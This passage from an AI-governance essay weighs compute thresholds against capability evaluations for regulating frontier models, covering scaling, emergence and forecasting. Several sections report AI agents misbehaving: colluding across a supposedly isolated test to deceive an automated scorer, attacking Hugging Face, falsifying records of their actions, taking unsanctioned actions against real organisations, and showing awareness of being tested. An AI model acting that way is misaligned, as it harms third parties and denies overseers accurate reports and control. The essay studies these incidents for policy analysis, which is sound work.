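These comparisons count against the ranking claim, although they are based on parameters rather than compute. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with half the parameters and twice the data takes the same compute to train. The comparisons are weak evidence against the coverage claim, because Falcon, BLOOM and the small models that beat them were not contenders for the best model in the world. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes the stronger claim that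 small models trained on little data can themselves "set a capability frontier". This is plausible for a single task, where a specialised model can lead. For general-purpose models, Epoch's estimates include near misses like Qwen3-235B Thinking, but no clear example of a model that set the frontier with less than 10^25 operations of training compute.

Hooker explains the small models' success by arguing that data, training methods and architecture account for much of the performance that people credit to compute. Developers can remove duplicates and poor text from the training data and get the same result with less training. They can also give a model tools, a search function or a context window long enough to hold whole books, with little or no extra training compute. A new architecture can change the relationship between compute and performance altogether, as the transformer did for language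 models, and Hooker expects another such change.

Heim and Koessler agree that algorithms improve, but they expect the effect to build up gradually, and they hold that architecture and training algorithm have mattered much less than compute. They add that a company can't get around a threshold simply by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a worse model. This answers the worry about evasion well, but it doesn't settle whether a threshold captures the most capable models. That depends on whether the companies with the largest runs also have the best methods. Usually they do, so a better method improves large models as well as small ones. The exception is a method that works on small models before anyone can apply it to large ones.

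One part of Hooker's essay may even support the case for a compute trigger. She argues that scaling up a model mostly improves it on rare features of its data, since small models already learn the common ones, and she treats this as a sign of inefficiency. But if the knowledge that makes a model dangerous is also rare in the data, as expert knowledge tends to be, it makes sense to look for it in models from the largest training runs.

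Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws forecast loss, and they often rest on fewer than a hundred models. Forecasts of particular abilities vary a lot, since code generation is fairly regular and other tasks are erratic. She therefore sees no scientific reason for picking 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. This is a serious problem for the risk-proxy argument, which depends on knowing how much compute makes a known danger serious. It is a smaller problem for the novelty argument, because the difficulty of prediction is one of its premises. Heim and Koessler similarly reply that regulators cover these models because they might be dangerous, without being sure that they are.

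She also found the unit poorly defined. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, and the laws did not specify how to count this. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. If Epoch's estimate of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP reflects the 22 billion, counting all 235 billion would give about 5.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. The lower figure seems right, since the laws count operations that chips perform. Still, Heim and Koessler's argument that measurement details are not critical when compute grows fourfold a year is too quick, because the two figures differ by more than tenfold.

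Two of her complaints are about what a threshold leaves out. One is that two models with the same training FLOP get the same classification even if the developer has trained only one of them to refuse harmful requests. The other is that some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, grow with scale far below either threshold. Heim and Koessler would use the examination that a threshold triggers to tell safe models from unsafe ones, and would address bias, privacy and copyright through rules for all models or for particular uses.

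Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to catch the top 5 to 10 per cent of models, ranked on an index of several measures. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to revise thresholds and add other measures, but they dispute whether anything besides compute can serve as the first filter, before there is a model to test.

### Capability gained after the first run

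Hooker's remaining objection, which has held up best, is that developers can raise a model's capability after pre-training in ways that add little to its FLOP count. She cites an estimate of a five- to twentyfold gain, which Heim and Koessler also use. They replied that post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, partly because some of the techniques work better on larger models. They suggested that regulators could allow for future gains with a roughly tenfold safety margin.

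Both texts predate the spread of reasoning models, such as o1. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Epoch estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. It also estimates that the new techniques let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance, though it calls this a rough figure that depends on the benchmark.

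Applied to a hypothetical model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, the estimate works out like this:

older method: 2 × 10^26 + 2 × 10^24 ≈ 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP

reasoning method: 2 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^24 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The two models perform about equally well. Both lie above 10^25, but only the first lies above 10^26. A regulator who worried about models like the first and followed Heim and Koessler's advice on a safety margin would have set the threshold at 10^25, which covers both. Their prediction about post-training was therefore fairly accurate. The American threshold has no such margin.

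GPT-5 also shows why the new method appeared first in a smaller model. This kind of reinforcement learning takes many experiments and specially designed training problems, and the experiments cost more on a large model. According to Epoch, OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, data and compute to do this with a model the size of GPT-4.5, so it trained a smaller one as far as it could. This is a problem for the novelty argument, because developers try new techniques where experiments cost less, and an ability that comes from a new technique may well appear first below the largest scale. Epoch also finds that progress on its capability index sped up around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

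Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the change could outlast one generation of models. He defines the "pretraining frontier" as the most that companies can achieve by scaling up pre-training alone with the resources they have. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and one suspected cause was a shortage of good text. He cites an estimate that the world's supply is about 300 trillion tokens, compared with some 15 trillion used for a leading model. Caputo notes that people in the field disagree about whether the limit is near. If it is, he expects more companies to reach the frontier by more varied routes, so regulators could no longer just watch a few firms with very large clusters.

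Epoch, by contrast, expected developers to return to bigger runs once they had learned to apply reinforcement learning at scale, because it would then require large amounts of compute. On that view, the dip in training compute with GPT-5 was temporary. Without compute figures for the leading models of 2026, outsiders cannot tell which forecast has been more accurate.

Distillation is another way to make a capable model with less compute. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". The student can be nearly as capable as the teacher while staying under a compute threshold that the teacher exceeds. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes this as a possible way around the EU's 10^25 line, but notes that regulators can still classify the student using benchmarks and other indicators. The American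 definitions of a frontier model include no test of capability, so regulators can't use them to classify the student that way. Distillation is still a fairly mild problem for coverage, because the student learns from an existing model that is at least about as capable. If that teacher is above the threshold, its developer has duties before the student exists.

Developers can also use more compute when running a trained model, a stage called inference, by letting it reason for longer or having it produce many answers and picking the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the training threshold as powerful as one above it, and cites a test in which performance kept rising as inference compute increased ten-thousandfold. For a given model, the gains eventually level off, and getting past that point takes researchers considerable time,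 so a model of GPT-4's generation might make little use of a hundred thousand times more inference. The owner of a larger model can buy more inference too, which makes it less likely that a small model would overtake the best one. But a dangerous ability could still appear months after release because someone paid for a longer inference run, and a measure of training compute would not reflect the change.

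### Counting all the training compute

The obvious fix is to count every operation that goes into a model, and both the EU and California have moved in that direction. For the first reasoning models, this made almost no difference. In the example above, including post-training raises the total only from 2.0 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A full count weights all operations equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning in those early models improved them far more than one spent on pre-training.

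The full count works better as a technique matures. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the example model's post-training would match its pre-training after four months, for a total of 4 × 10^25. After eight months the total would be 2.2 × 10^26, above the American threshold. Epoch didn't think such growth could last much more than a year, because post-training would by then make up a large part of the whole budget. Counting everything is therefore the better rule now, but a new method adds substantially to the count only after its early gains, which take little compute and come when the abilities are newest.

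Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and Epoch raises but does not settle the question of how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student's total. The EU includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is usually far less than the compute used to train the model that generates it. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates 1 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP gives 6 × 10^24, still under the EU's threshold. Adding the teacher's own training compute, perhaps 10^26 FLOP or more, would put the student well above the threshold, along with every other small model trained on the same outputs.

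Inference compute can't sensibly count toward the total, because the amount depends on what each user does. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold for pre-training and adding a smaller, separate one. The smaller threshold would make most sense if it applied only to models designed to use large amounts of inference.

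### Models that catch up later

Defenders of compute triggers answer many of these examples by arguing that a model trained with less compute usually matches the frontier some months after a larger one, when the ability is no longer new. If a regulator has already examined the first model with an ability, missing the fifth does little harm to a rule meant to detect novelty. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking fit this pattern, because neither led the index when it was released.

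The delay is short. Epoch found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison by country, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Four months may be too little time to learn what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested monitoring a model whose safety is uncertain for about a year before treating it as safe. At that average gap, an open model of similar capability would arrive four months into the year.

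Epoch's figure is only an indirect measure of how soon low-compute models catch up, because open-weight models can also be trained with large amounts of compute. In 2025 the two groups overlapped heavily, since the leading open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot used less than 10^25 FLOP, but their successors may have used more. The real gap in capability may also be longer than four months. Epoch cautions that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so.

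Models with the same index score can have different abilities because the index averages over many tests. A model that matches an earlier one overall may be weaker at some things and better at others, and one of the things it does better could be new. An open-weight release also changes who can use an ability. Epoch expects frontier capabilities to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. People can modify an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, which may be a good reason to regulate it, though that reason mostly concerns risk rather than novelty.

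The reply about late arrivals does not apply when the model trained with less compute comes first. GPT-5 was the most capable model on Epoch's index when OpenAI released it, and Epoch estimates that it used about two-thirds of the compute that would have made it a frontier model under American state law.

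## Whether unforeseen dangers appear first in the most advanced models

The second premise of the novelty argument combines the claims that new dangers appear first in the most capable models and that nobody can reliably predict them. These claims are in slight tension. If dangers appeared predictably as models grew, regulators would know to examine the largest models, but they could also foresee each danger and write a specific rule for it. Dangers that appeared at random would be unpredictable, but regulators would then have less reason to focus on the largest models. The premise therefore depends on an intermediate case, in which the next very large model will probably do something new but nobody can predict what. Two papers from 2022 described language models in much this way.

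### Predictable loss and sudden abilities

Developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller training runs, but *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that they cannot forecast its specific abilities this way. The paper's clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, an early family of OpenAI models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, the 13-billion version 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent.

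Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance on one task to forecasting the weather for one day, which is harder than forecasting it for a whole season. Loss is an average over everything in the data, and any single task contributes so little to it that performance on the task can jump while the loss barely changes.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected scores from earlier studies and plotted them against training compute. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The score of Google's LaMDA made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP.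 Most of the abilities they list appeared between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which was a very large amount of training compute at the time.

In one of their cases, experts misjudged why performance had stayed flat as compute increased. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can identify which sense of a word a sentence uses. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance when given a single example. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of about the same size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM with the same basic design as GPT-3 but 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it beat chance, which showed that more compute was enough without the suggested redesign.

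The same paper has evidence that new abilities do not always require more compute. On 14 tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models performed at about chance, while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better with fewer parameters and less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data may explain the difference. The result shows that the amount of compute at which an ability appears can change with how a model is trained. It is not a clear case of a smaller model gaining an ability first, because Google also trained a PaLM model almost nine times as large, which probably had these abilities too.

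Uncertainty remains even after training, because nobody can try every input. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, worked out how to make it discuss any subject, which effectively gave them general access to the model. The researchers also had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use a language model for this, and they chose it to show how a harmful ability can go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. A danger may therefore exist in a model for months before anyone sees it, which makes it hard to tell which model had it first.

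### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation: the models improve gradually, and all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must write an answer L digits long and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and errors in different digits are independent, then:

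chance of a correct answer ≈ p^L

For a five-digit answer, the results are:

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount in each row, while the score for whole answers rises from almost nothing to more than half. A researcher who had tested only the models at 0.5 and 0.9 would report a sudden new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in different digits aren't independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published results.

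Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each digit right one time in five will get a five-digit answer right about once in 3,000 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it would almost certainly score zero and seem to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated many more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tried scored above chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and the source of many claims of emergence. Over 92 per cent of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When they rescored the LaMDA models with a rule that gives credit according to how much probability a model puts on the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

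Other researchers dispute how far this explanation goes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test in three ways, two of which gave partial credit. On all three, performance began to rise only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in smooth measures and in models' internal workings during training.

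For a regulator, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. An intruder who completes 30 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network hasn't taken it over. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only in hindsight. They see a jump on the natural measure, look for another measure that rises gradually, and then conclude that they could have predicted the jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

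Still, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument weakens the premise for anticipated risks. If people can name a dangerous task and break it into steps, they can measure today's models' success on each step and roughly estimate when models will be able to do the whole task.

### Forecasting from smaller models

Since 2023, researchers have tried to turn this idea into a method. Some have a model attempt a problem many times, so that even a tiny chance of success can be detected. Others fine-tune small models on a task, which makes the jump in ability appear at a smaller model size, and use that result to estimate where the jump would occur without fine-tuning. The results are mixed and depend a good deal on how researchers define prediction.

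Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They wanted to know how many followed a simple curve that researchers could extend to larger models:

task score = a × e^(c × x) + b

Here x is a measure of the model's loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, fitted well. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed only noise or no trend. Small changes in method could also change the trend. Performance on one common-sense test rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in another, although the two studies shared several training datasets. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may solve some of these problems, and one flat trend in their data seems to have come from testing too narrow a range of models.

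A 2025 project called DataDecide produced a more encouraging result. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), smooth measures made results on five well-known benchmarks more than 80 per cent predictable with 0.01 per cent of the target model's compute. At that ratio, a forecast for a run of 10^26 FLOP would require a run of 10^22 FLOP. But DataDecide was designed to help developers choose between training datasets, which is easier than predicting when a new ability will appear. The DataDecide models that Lourie and colleagues reused also had at most 1 billion parameters, so a forecast about frontier models would extend the method far beyond models of that size.

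Average performance across many tasks is also easier to forecast than performance on a single task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites researchers who could predict combined performance on BIG-Bench from compute, but not performance on individual tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a study that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

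The most precise forecasts so far come from examining the internal workings of very small models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point. Each learned to continue a repeated pattern in text, but at a different time in training. A simpler internal mechanism always formed first, and when it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). The mechanism typically formed about 15 per cent of a training run before the ability appeared.

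The researchers then tried to make their method fail. They built an artificial language in which the simpler mechanism was useful for another reason, and trained ten models that could not gain the full ability. The warning sign still appeared in all ten. A further condition removed the false alarms, but the researchers could write it only because they understood how the ability worked. They limit their claim to small models and to abilities that already have a name and a known precursor.

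All of these methods start with an ability that somebody has named. The claim that nobody can predict the risks is therefore only partly true of anticipated risks, and it may become less true as forecasting improves. It is true of unforeseen risks almost by definition, but this doesn't show that such risks exist or that they appear in the largest models, so the premise also needs evidence from actual cases.

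### The frontier dangers of 2026

Hacking is the best-documented danger, because the British government's AI Security Institute has tested models for it since 2023. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow to 2.8 times its starting value at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second.

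February's estimate looked fairly solid, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. The next two models the Institute reported on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend implied. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen other hacking tests and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

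The Institute had never offered its curve as a forecast, and it had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Both models completed nearly all of these, so it's hard to say how far above the trend they were. The episode is still a fair example of predicting an anticipated risk. Everyone concerned knew which danger was growing and roughly how fast, yet the estimates of its timing were out of date within months.

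The AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks show the all-or-nothing effect in a dangerous capability. One simulation, the takeover of a company network, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

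A month later, the Institute had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, going from three successes in ten to six would require the success rate on each step to rise only from about 96 to 98 per cent. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, so within weeks a second company had a model that could do it.

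These results support the weaker form of the novelty argument. Writers on AI had named cyberattacks as a danger by 2023, the Institute had built a test for them, and the first model to finish the test was among the most advanced in the world. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. This view further supports the argument, because if it is correct, a company can produce a dangerous model without intending to, and a rule aimed only at people who build hacking tools would not cover that model.

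An incident in July 2026 comes closer to an unforeseen danger. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills by having tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) attempt separate problems. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible problems, and they worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn more about how the scoring worked.

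Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR stands by its conclusions.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had not expected so many agents to take part or to communicate so much, and she had wrongly assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to their problems. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group, and that they put serious effort into falsifying the records of what they had done. In about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, an agent had disguised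 at least one of its actions, though only on a small scale.

Whether this danger was unforeseen depends on how narrowly one describes it. Anderljung and colleagues had included evading human control in their list in 2023, and researchers had written about collusion between AI agents well before 2026. Cotra's surprise is stronger evidence than most people's would be, because she studies these risks for a living and knew the outline of the attack before she began. But she was surprised mostly by the scale and form of the behaviour, which came to light during a test of something else.

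The incident also complicates the link with training compute. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the same tests. That model was therefore advanced, but apparently not exceptionally large. Several factors that training compute doesn't measure seem to have mattered as much: OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, it was running many agents at once, and some of them had tasks they couldn't complete honestly.

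In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in ten of its 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent took action against real people or organisations without permission. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without some of its usual protections against misuse, took the other two. Scientific American reports that the test involved seven models, that the Institute had deliberately given them internet access, and that it found no evidence of harm to anyone. Because only two of the seven models took such actions in the same challenge, the test is better evidence than a single incident, but how much better depends on how evenly the Institute divided the runs among the models.

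### Harms that began elsewhere

AI models far from the frontier have caused plenty of harm. Sexual deepfakes began to spread in late 2017, when Reddit users shared pornographic videos in which they had replaced the performers' faces with celebrities' faces. They used small, specialised image models that could run on a home computer. MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that produced thousands of candidate poisons when researchers reversed its goal, was also a specialised model. A compute trigger at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would not have covered any of these models.

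It would be unfair to fault compute triggers for missing narrow models like these, because legislators can write specific rules for them. But if the premise is about new dangers in general, it still fails, because deepfakes were a new danger that did not involve the most capable models of the day.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is a different sort of counterexample, because people noticed the danger long before it became widespread. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a user's statements into questions. He was troubled by how readily people confided in it. The problem became serious only once millions of people were talking to chatbots every day. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back within days. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then and well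 behind the frontier. Examining a new model before release would probably reveal little about a harm that develops over months of use and depends on how many people use it.

Even in hacking, some of the danger may have been present in earlier models. An attacker has to find a software flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but Epoch was less sure that it was better at finding them. In April 2026, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above that level. Anthropic had offered companies up to $100 million of free use of its models to search for flaws, so the rise may be partly due to people searching harder.

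AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small models with public parameters can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw someone else has found is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so the claim is weaker evidence than it seems. Better evidence comes from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools his project had used before.

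### Reading a short and selected record

The table sets these cases side by side.

| Case | Model | At the frontier? | Had people described the danger? | Did a test for it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | ELIZA in 1966; later, mass-market chatbots | Not necessarily | Yes, since the 1960s | No standard test; wide use showed the extent of the problem |
| Sexual deepfakes, from 2017 | Small, specialised image models | No | Partly; faked photographs were an old problem | No; it came to light in use |
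| Designs for poisons | MegaSyn, a drug-design tool | No | Yes, in general terms | No standard test; an experiment revealed it |
| Completing a simulated 32-step attack, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding software flaws in bulk, spring 2026 | Mythos Preview, though earlier models could find some of them | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but the existing tests were too easy for the newest models |
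| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Several OpenAI models, mainly an internal one | Yes | Mostly; its scale and the agents' cooperation surprised an investigator | No; the agents were taking a test of hacking skill |
| Unsanctioned actions against real people, reported August 2026 | Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one run | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No; the agents were taking a test of hacking skill |

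The frontier cases all involve a long series of skilled actions, where a small improvement at each stage makes the whole task possible. The other cases needed only one convincing output, a narrow skill or a very large number of users. This pattern makes sense, and it suggests a narrower premise that is easier to defend: dangers that depend on sustained, skilled work by a general-purpose model tend to appear first in the most advanced models. But three of the seven cases in the table are hacking results from two companies' frontier models, all within about five months, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

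The table contains no clear example of a danger that nobody had described. A critic could say that people have so far imagined dangers well before the technology could produce them, and that a good list of anticipated risks would have been enough. A defender could answer that it's always possible to find an earlier description vague enough to fit. "Evading human control" covers almost anything an AI agent might do wrong, and it would not have led OpenAI to check whether a thousand isolated agents could find one another. A fair standard is whether somebody could have written a test from the description. By that standard the Hugging Face attack was probably an anticipated risk that OpenAI failed to prevent, since the existing work on collusion between agents was specific enough to suggest a test. The seven cases therefore give the stronger form of the novelty argument very little direct support,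 but they are far too few to show that unforeseen dangers don't occur.

The way people search for dangers also affects where they find them. The AI Security Institute describes extensive research on more than 30 frontier systems, and AI companies spend most of their testing effort on their newest models. If nine-tenths of all testing went to frontier models, about nine-tenths of newly discovered dangers would turn up there, even if older models had the same ones. Selection favors examples from less advanced models in the case of deepfakes, which became well known because they had identifiable victims, and in any list of counterexamples that a critic set out to collect.

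The best protection against this bias is to give older models the same test. The Institute did so with its 32-step attack, and earlier models failed to finish, which makes this the most convincing frontier case in the table. Even so, an earlier model may have been able to finish. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, but if its true success rate were one in ten, it would still fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time. The Institute also found that models kept making progress as their inference compute increased, so an older model with a larger budget might have got further.

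No compute figures are public for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but all three may well be above 10^26 FLOP, in which case a compute trigger would have covered them. But size doesn't seem to explain the differences among them. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview doubled the success rate of the older one without being a new model, and OpenAI's internal model stood out for its behaviour rather than its scale.

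Regulators would learn more from repeating the Hugging Face episode with older models, in a properly sealed environment, than from another list of incidents. Researchers could give a thousand copies of a 2025 model the same impossible problems and the same chance to communicate. If the copies gave up, the danger would be specific to newer models, as the premise requires. If they organised themselves in the same way, the danger would have existed for a year or more, and people would have missed it because nobody had run so many agents together.

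## Whether capability tests could replace compute as the trigger

The novelty argument assumes that regulators could not just test what a model can do and ignore how much computation went into it. Its third premise is that no capability test can pick out the right models in advance. This premise is too strong for anticipated risks, since evaluators already test models for hacking skill and several other dangers. It holds much better for unforeseen risks because of how people build these tests.

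### How evaluators build a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified harmful thing. Evaluators describe a threat, write tasks that stand in for it, try to get the model's best performance on them (elicitation), and decide what result would count as dangerous.

The threat description limits what the evaluators can conclude. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, but the judgment covered only the risks from the automation of AI research and from "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. It did not cover whether the model could help someone make a poison.

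METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the remaining steps for one well-known suite. It contains over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to try them and records how long they take. It then gives the model suitable tools, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Finally, it fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

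chance of success on a task = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A company or regulator can choose a value of h as a threshold.

Nobody could carry out these steps for a danger they had not thought of. They wouldn't know what tasks to write, what result to count as a pass, or whether a change of tools had brought out the ability. AI models don't yet seem able to shorten the delay between describing a danger and testing for it, though they may one day. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

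### What a failed test leaves open

A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task may still be able to do it. With METR's six attempts per task, a model whose true success rate was 39 per cent would fail all six about one time in 20. Evaluators would need about 300 straight failures to be similarly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

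A model that refuses a task can also appear unable to do it. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of difficult professional tasks in 11 fields, on which the best model scored 12 per cent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the benchmark's makers think safety filters lowered the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came first, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came third. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, Astra would have come first. Evaluators therefore have to test a model without its safeguards to find out what it could do if someone removed them.

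Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it observed "substantial situational awareness", including reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often this occurred. Such awareness makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model hid any ability. METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less in its tests, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

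Tests can also come too late. A developer can test unfinished versions during training, but by then there is already a model to steal. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model, so a rule that required tests only before public release might not have applied in time.

Testing every model would also take a lot of time. METR's test suite requires about 1,000 runs per model and takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious successes by hand. METR says it has limited capacity, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published result. At that pace, one team would need 19 to 38 years to test 1,000 models for this one kind of ability.

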